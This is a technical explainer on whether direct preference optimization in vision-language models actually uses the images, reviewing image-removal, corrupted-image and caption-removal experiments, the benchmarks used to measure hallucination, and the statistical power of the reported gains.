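# Image-removal tests of direct preference optimization in vision-language models

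## DPO on images and text, and what removing the image tests

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for text. Researchers soon applied it to vision-language models, which take images as input, mostly hoping to reduce hallucination. An image-removal test repeats that training with every image removed from the data and compares the two trained models. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on a small model, which scored about the same on a hallucination benchmark whether or not its training data included the images. This is odd because the training was supposed to tie the model's answers more closely to the image.

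### The model and its errors

A vision-language model is a language model with a vision encoder and a connector attached. In LLaVA, which much of this research builds on, the vision encoder is CLIP, which turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. The connector in the original LLaVA is a single linear layer that projects these vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model, Vicuna, processes the projected vectors together with the question's words and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Bunny-v1.0-3B, the model in the 2024 experiment, has the same layout but uses SigLIP as the encoder and Phi-2 as the language model.

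The language model has had far more training than the link between it and the image encoder. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compares the 150,000 synthetic image dialogues used to train LLaVA with the more than 100 million examples in Flan, a text-only instruction set. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) argues that the mismatch can cause errors even when the language model is factual on its own and the encoder's features are good enough.

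Hallucination here means content in a response that the image does not support. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied the simplest kind, mentions of objects that are not in the image. One captioning model described "a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" when the photograph had no bench. Rohrbach and colleagues attributed such errors partly to language priors, meaning word sequences that are likely whatever the picture shows. Another caption wrongly included a fork with a plate of broccoli, and "fork" was also the top guess of a language model given only the preceding words. Sun and colleagues use the term more broadly to include wrong colours, counts, spatial relations and surroundings.

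### A preference pair

Suppose an image shows a laptop, a red cup and a book on a desk, and the question is "What is on the desk?" One response is "A laptop, a red cup and a book." The other is "A laptop, a red cup and a mouse." A judge who can see the image labels the book answer as chosen and the mouse answer as rejected. The image, the question, the two responses and the judge's labels make up one training example.

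Preference datasets differ in how they determine which response is preferred. Sun and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach ranking, in which people or a stronger model order responses sampled from models. VLFeedback, which has 80,000 examples, also uses ranking, with GPT-4V grading responses from a pool of 12 models. The alternative is construction, in which one response is edited to produce the other. In the RLHF-V dataset, annotators correct a model's mistakes to get the chosen response. In POVID, the dataset and method of Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4V adds mistakes to a correct answer to get the rejected one.

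The two desk answers have the same length and style, so only the image shows which is right. A language prior would, if anything, favour the mouse. Real pairs are often less closely matched. The text-only signal is whatever in the question and the two responses predicts the label without the image, and it could be as simple as chosen responses tending to be shorter.

### The loss

Before DPO, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback: train a separate reward model on the preference labels, then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one loss can do both jobs. They begin with the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r$ is the reward of each response and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any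 number into the range from 0 to 1. Maximizing reward minus a penalty for drift has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ depends only on the input, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when their rewards are subtracted.

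For a vision-language model the input $x$ is an image $m$ and a question $q$. Without the normalizing term, the reward that the model's own probabilities imply for a response $y$ is

$$r(m,q,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\big]$$

and the loss on one preference pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$ given image $m$ and question $q$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model before DPO. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss penalizes moving away from the reference; Wang and colleagues use 0.1. The quantity $r(m,q,y)$ is the response's implicit reward,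 which is positive if training has made the response more likely than under the reference model and negative if less likely. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the reward margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. To reach a margin of 2 with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of $e^{20}$ relative to the reference, accumulated over every token in which the responses differ. The loss is then about 0.13. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.12, so pairs that the model already orders correctly contribute little further change.

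Written out in full, the loss contains four probabilities, two for each response, and the same image $m$ appears in all four. These probabilities can depend on the image, but no term in the formula measures how the probability of a response changes when the image changes.

### The logic of the control

Ordinary DPO uses the loss above with the correct image. Image-removed DPO, which Wang and colleagues call "DPO (No Image)", uses the same pairs and labels but replaces every $\pi(y\mid m,q)$ with $\pi(y\mid q)$, in both the reference model and the trained model. The experimenters then test both DPO-trained models on the same benchmark, including its images. If ordinary DPO teaches the model something that depends on the images, image-removed DPO cannot teach it, and its model should score lower. If the scores match, the gain on that benchmark did not require images during training.

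A model trained with image-removed DPO can still process images. With no image in the input, no gradient reaches the vision encoder or the connector, so both keep the abilities they had before and process the test images as usual. If the model matches one trained with the images included, the match therefore concerns what the preference training added, and does not mean that the finished model ignores images.

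A match also means little if ordinary DPO barely changed the score, because there was little gain to lose by removing the images. Equal scores can also come from different changes. One model might mention fewer false objects because it uses the image better, while another might do so because it mentions fewer objects of any kind.

A lower score after image-removed DPO could come partly from a mismatch between training and testing, because the model trains on questions about missing pictures but is tested with the pictures present. Two variants keep an image in the input. Corrupted-image DPO uses a blurred, pixelated, edited or noised version, and swapped-image DPO uses an image from another example. Swapping is the cleaner check on whether the right image matters, since the model still trains on an intact photograph and only the match between photograph and responses is broken.

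### Three jobs for a damaged image

Papers on preference training use damaged images for different purposes, and their similar vocabulary makes the experiments easy to confuse. An experiment provides the kind of control just described only if it trains with the same damaged image as input for both responses.

| Training | Chosen side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | correct image, better response | correct image, worse response |
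| Image-removed DPO | no image, better response | no image, worse response |
| Corrupted-image DPO | damaged image, better response | same damaged image, worse response |
| Swapped-image DPO | wrong image, better response | same wrong image, worse response |
| POVID, noise term | clean image, better response | noised image, response generated from it |
| Image-conditional loss | correct image, better response | worse image, same response |

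**Damaged image as training input.** In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on response pairs whose images they had blurred, pixelated or edited. The run was a side check on whether their own method's gains came from its loss or simply from training on more perturbed data, but it belongs with the image-removal tests.

**Rejected responses from noised images.** In its second stage, POVID adds diffusion noise to the image and has the model being trained generate a rejected response from it. At each position, the model picks the most probable next token given the noised image and the preceding words of the chosen response. The rejected response therefore mostly repeats the chosen one and differs mainly at words that depend on the image. For example, after "There are a knife and", moderate noise makes "fork" more probable than the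 correct "plate", while too much noise makes "pixel" the most probable.

POVID's published loss scores the rejected response with the noised image as input and the chosen response with the clean image, so the two sides differ in image as well as wording. Amirloo and colleagues, who reimplemented the idea, score both responses on the clean image, which makes their version an ordinary DPO loss with an unusual source of rejected responses. Neither version tests whether the image matters to what DPO learns.

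**Damaged image as the rejected item.** An image-conditional loss keeps the response fixed and compares its implicit reward under two images, a good one $m_w$ and a worse one $m_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(m_w,q,y_w) - r(m_l,q,y_w)\big)$$

An image contrast compares the same response under the original image and a worse one, so a change in the model that makes the response more likely by the same factor under both images leaves the margin at zero. Wang and colleagues add a term for this contrast to the ordinary loss, using a random crop of the original as the worse image. Luo and colleagues use the same contrast in Image-DPO, with blurred, pixelated and edited images. Both methods are proposed remedies, so their gains are at most indirect evidence about what the ordinary loss leaves out.

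### The measures

**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 image-question pairs covering eight question types and 12 object topics. They designed the pairs so that an early LLaVA model would hallucinate on them. GPT-4 judges each response without seeing the image, using a list of the objects in it and a human-written answer. Scores run from 0 to 6, and higher is better. The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the judge finds a hallucination.

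**CHAIR**, from Rohrbach and colleagues, checks the objects mentioned in a response against human annotations of the image. Object-level CHAIR ($\text{CHAIR}_i$) is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and response-level CHAIR ($\text{CHAIR}_s$) is the share of responses that mention at least one such object. In the desk example, the mouse answer mentions three objects, one of which is not in the image, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3 and it counts as one hallucinating response in $\text{CHAIR}_s$. Wang and colleagues report both figures on a set of 300 items under the name Object HalBench.

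**AMBER** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) consists of 1,004 images with hand-made annotations of every visible object. Its generative part, the one relevant here, uses the single prompt "Describe this image." Its metrics include its own version of CHAIR, the share of responses that contain any hallucination, and object coverage, which is the share of the objects in the image that the response mentions. If the annotators of the desk photograph had listed laptop, cup, book, desk and window, the book answer would cover 3/5 of them. The answer "A laptop" would cover only 1/5 but have a perfect CHAIR of 0, so coverage needs to be reported alongside CHAIR.

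AMBER and Object HalBench compute CHAIR differently, so their figures are not interchangeable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that AMBER averages the figure over responses, whereas Object HalBench pools the counts over the whole set, which gives more weight to long responses with many objects. The main results table in *MDPO* confusingly labels the AMBER figure $\text{CHAIR}_s$, although AMBER's formula is a share of objects. Both measures remain in use; for example, *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports CHAIR and AMBER side by side.

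**ViLP**, from Luo and colleagues, directly tests whether models use the image. It has 300 questions that call for one-word answers, each with three images, mostly made with image generators. For one image, the correct answer is the one the question alone suggests (the tall animal with the longest neck is a giraffe), and accuracy on these 300 items is called Prior. The other two images contradict that expectation, for example by showing an elephant in the giraffe's place, and accuracy on these 600 items is called Score. Both parts can be run with or without a "distractor fact", a sentence before the question that points to the expected answer. Without images, GPT-4o got 92.33% on Prior with the distractor facts and 0% on Score. People got more than 98% on both.

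## Preference training with images removed, corrupted or swapped

Two research groups have published a version of this control for DPO. Wang and colleagues removed every image from the preference data before training Bunny, and Luo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on images they had blurred, pixelated or edited. Both found scores close to those from ordinary DPO, but ordinary DPO had barely improved either model.

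### Image-removed DPO on Bunny

By mid-2024 several groups had tried DPO on vision-language models, with uneven results that they often attributed to poor preference data. Wang and colleagues suspected that the loss failed to use the images. They started from Bunny-v1.0-3B, which had already been trained on 2 million image-text pairs and 1.3 million instruction examples. For preference training, they sampled 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, which they call Silkie, using only examples whose questions came from LLaVA's synthetic instruction set.

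They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32, or about 940 updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Most earlier work had also used around 10,000 pairs, so this was a fairly typical DPO run for its time.

For the second training run, they removed the images and tested the resulting model on MMHal-Bench. They report that it performed "similarly, or even slightly better" than the model trained with ordinary DPO. They show the scores in a figure but don't give the image-removed model's score in the text, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

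Wang and colleagues call the problem "unconditional preference", meaning that the model learns to prefer one response to another regardless of the image. They also suggest that DPO may make a model more likely to ignore the image when it answers. Their example is Bunny, which went along with a question that wrongly described the picture after ordinary DPO. The image-removal result supports the first idea better than the second, since equal scores do not show that either model ignores the test images.

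The description also leaves unclear what "removed" meant in practice. The loss formula contains no image, which suggests that the model trained on text-only prompts, with no image tokens in the sequence. But the paper also describes the run as training "with the visual signal removed", which could also mean a blank image. The two versions could train the model differently. The encoder still produces a full grid of features for a blank image, so a chosen response that lists a laptop and a cup would contradict the input, whereas nothing in a text-only prompt would contradict it.

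### What 96 questions can show

Wang and colleagues report that Bunny scored 2.11 out of 6 before preference training and 2.28 after ordinary DPO. Its total over the benchmark's 96 questions rose from about 203 points to 219. Three answers going from the lowest mark to the highest would have added 18 points, more than the whole gain. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 58% to 56%, or about two responses.

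The gain is also concentrated in one of the eight categories, each of which has 12 questions. Questions about the surroundings in a scene account for an increase of about 24 points, so the other seven categories together lost about 8 points.

Wang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary from question to question. A standard deviation of 2 is a reasonable assumption, since at a mean of 2.11 the largest possible value on this scale is about 2.9. The standard error of each mean, which measures how far it would typically move with a different set of 96 similar questions, is then

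$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{96}} \approx 0.20$$

If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 0.29, well above the gain of 0.17.

In fact both models answered the same questions, which helps. Some questions are hard for any version of Bunny, and if both versions score 0 on one of them, that question adds nothing to the difference. The more closely the two models' scores rise and fall together, the smaller the error:

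$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{2\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\sqrt{96}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The table gives the result for several values of $\rho$, under the same assumed standard deviation.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard error of the difference | Gain of 0.17, in standard errors | Approximate 95% range for the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
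| 0 | 0.29 | 0.6 | −0.40 to 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.8 | −0.23 to 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −0.08 to 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.9 | −0.01 to 0.35 |

The gain reaches two standard errors only if the correlation is above about 0.91. Two models that share nearly all their weights could be that correlated, but they write free-form answers, and a small change early in an answer can alter the rest. With a correlation of 0.5, a benchmark would need around 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.17.

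The comparison between ordinary and image-removed DPO has the same problem. Suppose the two scores were identical and the correlation was 0.5. The 95% range for the true difference would extend about 0.4 either side of zero, so the images could add more than twice the measured gain of ordinary DPO and this test could easily miss it. Alternatively, DPO may have done nothing useful for Bunny in either run.

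The benchmark can detect a large effect of the images. When Wang and colleagues added an image contrast to the loss, Bunny scored 2.96, which is 0.85 above the base model and nearly three standard errors even assuming no correlation between the two scores. Ordinary DPO did not gain nearly that much from its images.

Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty, because a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. Wang and colleagues report neither repeated seeds nor confidence intervals. The judge also adds noise. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they quote a score of 2.11 from earlier work and 2.19 from their own evaluation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, give LLaVA-1.5 scores of 1.54 and 1.49 on the same benchmark, depending on how they generated the answers. Different decoding settings and judge versions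 might explain much of that spread, and comparing models within one paper avoids most of it. Still, the two scores in *MDPO* differ by 0.08, about half of the gain from ordinary DPO.

Wang and colleagues report results for the image-removed model only on MMHal-Bench, the smallest of their three benchmarks. AMBER would have been a better place to run this control, because ordinary DPO had a clear effect there. It reduced the share of Bunny's image descriptions with a hallucination from 64.9% to 58.9%. Over about 1,000 images, that is 60 fewer descriptions with a hallucination, a difference of nearly three standard errors even if the two sets of descriptions are treated as independent. Object coverage fell only slightly, from 75.6% to 74.1%, so Bunny didn't improve simply by mentioning far fewer objects. The results on Object HalBench were less clear. The share of responses with a false object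 rose from 43.0% to 44.3%, while the share of mentioned objects that were false fell from 8.9% to 7.6%.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs and found that ordinary DPO did not improve on MMHal-Bench with more pairs, so more data might not have made the test easier.

### Corrupted-image DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B

Luo and colleagues made their own training data from photographs in existing datasets. They had a vision-language model choose an image generator or editor, write instructions for it, and then write questions and answers about the new images. In their ordinary DPO run, which they call Text-DPO, the model produced both the chosen and rejected answers, and ratings determined which was which. No human or stronger judge was involved, so the preference labels probably contain a fair number of mistakes.

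For the corrupted-image run they took the same questions and answer pairs, and applied the corruptions they had designed for Image-DPO to each image.

In the results table, the two ViLP columns cover the 600 items where the image contradicts the expected answer, with or without the distractor fact before the question. The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the percentages. MM-Vet is a benchmark of general visual reasoning.

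| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViLP Score, with distractor | ViLP Score, no distractor | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.67% (178 correct) | 37.67% (226) | 31.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 31.34% (188) | 37.83% (227) | none given |
| Corrupted-image DPO | 31% (186) | 37.5% (225) | 30.3 |
| Image-DPO | 34.17% (205) | 39.33% (236) | 32.3 |

With the distractor facts, ordinary DPO got 10 more answers right than the base model, and corrupted-image DPO got 8 more. Without them, ordinary DPO got one more right than the base model and corrupted-image DPO got one fewer. In each setting, corrupted-image DPO got two fewer answers right out of 600 than ordinary DPO, a negligible difference.

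But a gain of 10 answers is also hard to distinguish from chance. At 30% accuracy, the standard error of one model's score is about 11 answers. Because the models answer the same items, a better calculation uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. If $b$ items went from wrong to right and $c$ went from right to wrong, the net gain is $b-c$ and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}$. A net gain of 10 is at least two standard errors only if no more than 25 answers changed, for example 17 gained and 7 lost. The percentages don't show how many changed. Each question also appears with two images, so the 600 items provide less evidence than 600 independent ones would.

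Luo and colleagues tested five other published training methods on the same LLaVA model. The resulting models got between 167 and 198 of the 600 items right with the distractor facts, and two of them got one fewer right than the base model. The scores of 188 and 186 are in the middle of that range, so neither stands out from the results of preference training on quite different data.

Corrupted-image DPO also scored 0.8 points below the base model on MM-Vet. Training on corrupted images may hurt general visual reasoning, but it is equally possible that DPO on these self-generated answers hurts it regardless of the images. Distinguishing the two would require an MM-Vet score for the clean-image run, which the comparison doesn't include.

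Corruption is also a weaker treatment than removal. A blurred photograph of a desk can still show a red cup, and a pixelated one can still show that the scene is indoors. Semantic editing can make the chosen answer false, for example by replacing the book with a plant. The run therefore mixes images with less information and images with wrong information. How much information a blurred picture keeps depends heavily on the strength of the blur. When Luo and colleagues blurred and pixelated the test images, accuracy on the 600 contradicting items dropped quickly as the damage increased.

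Image-DPO, which draws on the same data pipeline, got 27 more answers right than the base model and 19 more than corrupted-image DPO. A net gain of 27 is at least two standard errors if no more than about 180 answers changed, a much looser limit than 25. So LLaVA-1.5-7B can probably improve on these items when the loss contrasts a good image with a bad one. The experiment is decent evidence that perturbed images alone did not produce Image-DPO's gain, which is the question Luo and colleagues set out to answer. It is weak evidence about what ordinary DPO learns from images, because ordinary DPO gained so little.

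### A removal test with a large effect

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, ran a related test that removed captions rather than images. Each example in their preference data has an image, a question, an accurate caption, and two responses, one with hallucinations and one without. They compared DPO with the captions in the input against DPO on the same data without them. This does not replicate the Bunny experiment, but the comparison follows the same logic. The figures below are percentages of responses with a hallucination.

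| Model and benchmark | Base model | DPO without captions | DPO with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | 52.7 | 27.4 | 5.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 35.5 | 25.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | 16.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER | 35.5 | 39.9 | 17.5 |

Without the captions, LLaVA's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was more than four times as high, and Qwen2-VL-2B did worse on AMBER than before DPO. So DPO can depend strongly on part of the input, and a removal test can detect this. The results may differ from Bunny's because captions are text, which a language model handles easily, while its link to the image encoder is weaker. This explanation is speculative, since the models, data and benchmarks all differ.

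Ko and colleagues also measured contextual preference gain, the reward margin with the caption in the input minus the margin without it, and the results seem to support the opposite conclusion. The gain clustered near zero for DPO and two of its variants. For DPO with captions, it stayed near zero or below throughout training. They describe these models as blind to context.

Yet the captions made a large difference to the hallucination rate, so a flat margin does not show that an input had no effect on training. This is partly a matter of scale. With $\beta = 0.1$, which they used, a change of 0.1 in the margin multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 2.7. Changes that look near zero on a chart of margins can therefore still matter when the model generates text. The same caution would apply to measuring image use by comparing margins with and without the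 image.

In another experiment, they masked captions at random during training, using the data for Qwen2-VL-2B. DPO reached a hallucination rate of 2.5% on Object HalBench with no masking, 9.6% with a masking probability of 0.3, and 13.0% with a probability of 0.5. Oddly, both masked rates are higher than the 6.0% for training with no captions. If captions simply help, training with half of them should give a rate between 2.5% and 6.0%. Perhaps a masked caption disturbs training in a way that a missing one does not, in which case the method of removal may matter as much as the amount removed, or perhaps single runs vary a lot.

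### Different null images give different results

An image-removal experiment must replace the image with something, even if only an empty space. Zhao and colleagues compared four replacements, but for generating text with a trained model rather than for training.

At each step, the method runs LLaVA-1.5 twice, once with the image features and once with a null version, and compares the probabilities of each possible next token. If a token is about as likely without the image as with it, the method treats it as a product of the language prior and penalizes it. How well this works depends on the null version, which defines what "without the image" means. The table gives the resulting scores on MMHal-Bench.

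| Null version of the image | Score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| All image features set to zero | 3.55 |
| A learned "no image" vector, trained on 100 held-out images | 3.48 |
| The image's own tokens in random order | 3.22 |
| Random noise with the same variance as the real features | 3.15 |

The scores span 0.40 points, more than twice what Bunny gained from ordinary DPO. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a degraded image still gives the model usable information, which reduces the contrast with the real image. That makes sense for the shuffled tokens in particular, because shuffling rearranges the tokens within one image and does not swap in a different image. Each token mostly describes one patch, so shuffling destroys the layout, but the token for a red cup is still in the input and the model may still recognize a cup.

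These figures need the same caution as Bunny's. With a standard error of about 0.2 per score, zeros and the learned vector are indistinguishable, and the gap between zeros and noise is between one and two standard errors if the scores are moderately correlated. Zhao and colleagues say they ran the comparison on a validation subset, yet the score for zeros is identical to their score on the full benchmark. If the subset was smaller, the standard errors are larger. They warn that a single GPT-based judge scores all the answers, and that their method tends to produce shorter, more cautious ones.

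Results from GPT-4o also suggest that a damaged image has a different effect from no image. Luo and colleagues tested it on 300 ViLP items where the question alone suggests the right answer, and found that it did worse with degraded images than with no images at all. It could have ignored the degraded images and still answered correctly, so presumably it was using what was still visible in them.

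The same null input can also have different effects in different models. InstructBLIP has learned query vectors between its image encoder and its language model. Zhao and colleagues found that setting the image features to zero barely changed that model's token probabilities, and attribute this to the learned queries dominating how the model combines image and text. LLaVA has no such queries, and its probabilities did change, so zeroing the features is a quite different test in each model.

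The choice of removal method might matter less for DPO than for text generation, because the reference model receives the same null image as the model in training. If a blank picture makes certain words more likely, it does so in both models, and the effect largely cancels out of the implicit reward at the start of training. But the gradients still depend on the input, so a model trained on black squares could learn something specific to them that might not carry over to real photographs. It is hard to say whether a blank-image version would give the same result without knowing which kind of removal Wang and colleagues used.

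### The missing swapped-image run

A limited search found no published DPO run with swapped images. It also found no repetition of the Bunny experiment with blank, black or noised images, although one may well appear in an appendix.

Several papers ran similar tests but did not provide the control. Wang and colleagues used random images as the worse image in their image-conditional loss, but kept the correct image on the chosen side. Bunny scored 2.81 with random images, compared with 2.96 with a small crop of the original. Ko and colleagues used noisy images as the degraded input in their own loss, which also trains on the clean input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, started from the premise that existing preference pairs are often "vision-agnostic", and proposed having the model generate its own pairs to avoid this. They also evaluated their trained model on degraded images,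 which tests its robustness rather than what ordinary DPO learned from the images in its training data.

The advantage of swapping images is that the model still trains on ordinary photographs like those in the test. Shuffling the images among the examples even keeps exactly the same pictures, questions and responses in the dataset.

Suppose the desk question now comes with a photograph of a beach. The loss still pushes the model to prefer "a laptop, a red cup and a book" to "a laptop, a red cup and a mouse", though nothing in the photograph bears on the choice. If ordinary DPO produced a solid gain and the swapped run matched it, this would be strong evidence that the gain did not depend on the right image. It would be stronger evidence than a match with images removed, because it would show that the gain persists even when the model has a real but irrelevant picture to attend to.

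A lower score would be harder to interpret. The chosen answer about the desk is false of the beach, so the swapped run trains the model to raise the probability of a response that contradicts the image, at least relative to another false response. This could teach the model to ignore images, a harm beyond the lost information. Running image-removed DPO as well would help identify the cause. If removal matched ordinary DPO while swapping fell behind, the wrong images would have caused the damage, rather than the absence of the right ones. If swapping matched ordinary DPO while removal fell behind, the cause would probably be the unusual input format.

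The choice of replacement image also matters. A beach would be an obvious mismatch, whereas a photograph of another desk would keep the topic and remove only the details, such as whether there is a book or a mouse. Using both would show whether ordinary DPO relies on the general scene or on the specific objects. Reshuffling the images in each epoch would also be sensible, so that the model doesn't see the same wrong pair three times.

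This test is most useful where ordinary DPO clearly works. Without captions, DPO on the data that Ko and colleagues used cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 27.4%. That 25-point reduction is large enough to measure how much of it remains when the images are wrong or missing, whereas the 0.17-point difference on MMHal-Bench was too small.

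## Why the preference loss can be fitted from text alone

The Bunny experiment is too small to show that ordinary DPO ignores images, but it might do so because a model can often widen the reward margin, and so lower the loss, using only the question and the two responses. Luo and colleagues say they contrasted images instead because a model can sometimes tell the good answer from the bad one by the text alone.

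### Splitting the margin in two

Adding and subtracting the log-probabilities that the trained and reference models give the response without the image splits the implicit reward into two parts:

$$r(m,q,y) = \underbrace{\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}\right]}_{\text{image part}}$$

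The text part is how much training changed the probability of the response when there is no image. The image part is how much training changed the boost, or penalty, that the image gives the response. Subtracting the rejected response's parts from the chosen response's parts gives a text margin $M_T$ and an image margin $M_I$, and the loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1+e^{-(M_T+M_I)}\right)$$

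Only the sum appears. In the desk example, where the book answer is right and the mouse answer is wrong, quite different changes to the model give the same loss:

| What changed in the model | Text margin | Image margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It mentions mice less in any answer about a desk | 2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| It responds more strongly to the book in the picture | 0 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Some of each | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
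| It mentions mice more in general, but the picture outweighs this | −1 | 3 | 0.13 |

The slope is the same too. Adding 0.1 to either margin lowers the loss by the same amount.

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a study of models trained to answer questions about pathology slides, argues that the ordinary DPO loss can be fitted from text alone. Both answers share a slide, so anything that raises both probabilities by the same factor cancels out of the loss. But the question alone still makes one answer more likely than the other, so, as the paper puts it, "the loss can fall without reading the tissue". If most training slides show no tumour, a model can lower its average loss by favouring "no tumour" whatever the slide shows.

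Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, measured something close to the two margins on LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each pair, they subtracted the log-probability of the hallucinated response from that of the accurate one, and compared this gap before and after ordinary DPO. With the image in the input, the gap grew by 18.54 nats (units of natural logarithm, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7). With zeros in place of the image features, one of several possible null images, it grew by 7.58 nats. The part that depended on the image grew by 11.25 nats. The last two figures don't sum exactly to the first, presumably because they estimated each shift from a separate distribution.

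At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used, the text margin was therefore about 0.8 and the image margin about 1.1. So this model did not fit the loss from text alone, although roughly 40% of the movement occurred without the image.

The image share may be an overestimate. The model trained only on inputs that contained images, so a habit unrelated to the picture's content, such as writing shorter lists, might carry over only partly when zeros replace the image. The calculation would then count the rest of the habit as image-dependent, even though any photograph would produce it. Comparing the correct image with a wrong one would avoid this.

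### Saturation

When the margin is split into a text part $M_T$ and an image part $M_I$, the weight on each pair's gradient is $\sigma(-(M_T+M_I))$. This weight multiplies the gradients of both parts, so a large text margin reduces the gradient for learning from the image.

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the model has learned a text-only gap of 30 nats on a pair, the margin is 3 and the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047.

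| Text-only gap (nats) | Text margin at $\beta=0.1$ | Gradient weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 7.58 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 13.9 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A gap of 30 nats multiplies the odds by about ten trillion, but over two responses of 100 tokens each, it takes only a 16% rise in the probability of every chosen token and a 14% fall in that of every rejected token. Differences in style or length can easily add up to a gap that large. For the two desk answers, which differ by a single word, such a gap would be extreme.

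All the tokens in a pair share one weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. In a long description of the desk, for example, the rejected response might be wordy and also mention the mouse. Once the model has a margin of 3 from the wordiness, the gradient at the word "mouse" shrinks by the same factor as everywhere else. *PairIT* (2026), which presents a method for improving molecules with a sequence model, bounds the gradient on a DPO pair by a constant times $e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the margin. Ordinary supervised training has no such pair-wide weight, because each token has its own loss.

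The image part doesn't stop growing the moment the weight gets small. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that training on a pair effectively ends when its gradient with respect to the log-ratio gap falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Solving for the gap at that point gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

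Text-only runs on a Qwen3-4B model suggested a $\tau$ of about 0.0006. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula then gives a total gap of about 51 nats at the end of training, so a text gap of 30 nats would leave about 21 for the image. With $\beta = 0.3$, the total is only about 21 nats, and the same text gap would leave nothing for the image. These numbers are only illustrative, since $\tau$ combines the effects of the optimizer's noise, the learning rate and the length of training. Varying $\beta$ would still help test whether saturation explains why a model neglects images, because the neglect should then get worse as $\beta$ rises.

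The measurement by Xie and colleagues also limits the argument. A text gap of 7.58 nats lowers the weight on a pair's gradient only to 0.32. Some pairs will have had much larger gaps, but for the typical pair in that run, the text part left most of the gradient in place.

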